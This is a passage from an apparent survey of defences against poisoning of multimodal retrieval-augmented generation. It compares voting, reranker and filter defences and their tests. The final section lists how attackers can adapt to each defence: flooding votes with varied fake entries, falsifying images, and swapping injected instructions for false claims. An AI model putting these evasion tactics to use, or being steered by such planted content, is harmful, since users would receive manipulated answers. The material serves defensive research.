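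All three would be useful in the lighthouse example. If F and G came from the same contributor, the system could give that contributor one vote, turning the two-to-one defeat into a tie. An image that ranks highly for questions about ferries, museums and lighthouses would stand out, as the global attacks' images should. The system could measure influence by removing one entry at a time and checking whether the answer changes. But a genuine photograph that is the only one to show the right colour would have just as much influence as a false one, so this test can identify entries worth checking but can't establish which are false. An attacker can also get around a limit of one vote per contributor by opening several accounts.

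### Different model families in the two roles

Using one family of models to rerank and another to answer is a plausible precaution, but nobody seems to have tested it as a defence. The best evidence for it is that the full-access attack by Ha and colleagues was weaker when the reranker and the answer generator were different models. Shereen and colleagues also found, in their experiments on scanned pages, that a page optimised to fool one judge did not fool the others. Both results concern perturbations, which depend on a particular model's weights.

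The case for using a reranker from a different model family is much weaker when any model can read the material. Edited photographs misled the six generators in *Vis-Poison* at nearly the same rate, although the models came from five different companies. If a clear picture shows a green lighthouse, a reranker from a different family would see it too. Different families may also share training data or image encoders, so they may make the same mistakes.

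### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Chen, Tsai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adaptive text injections succeeded against every combination of model and defence tested. Tests of the defences described here vary in how well they account for adaptive attackers.

| Defence | Stage | Attack in the tests | Did the attack adapt to the defence? |
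|---|---|---|---|
| Field-Selector | Choice of the final answer | False text and misleading images | No, prepared in advance |
| ARGUS | Generator | Instructions in images, video and sound | No, a fixed test instruction |
| ProGRank | Reranking, text only | Added or edited passages | In some tests |

ProGRank's developers report that it also works against adaptive attacks designed to evade it. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation Against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for a text filter that looks for abnormal changes in perplexity, a measure of how predictable the words are, and flags passages that closely resemble one another. Flagging near-copies would hinder an attacker who needs a majority. With pictures, however, the same filter might flag a genuine photograph together with its edited copy, and it could not identify which to remove.

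The easiest way for an attacker to adapt depends on the defence. Against a vote, an attacker can add entries until they outnumber the genuine ones, varying them enough to pass a search for duplicates. Against Field-Selector, the attacker can falsify the picture and leave the text alone, or choose questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Against ARGUS, the attacker can replace an instruction with a false statement. For example, the caption "Recommend this hotel" could become "This hotel has won a prize". A fair test of each defence would include these attacks, none of which requires access to the models' weights.
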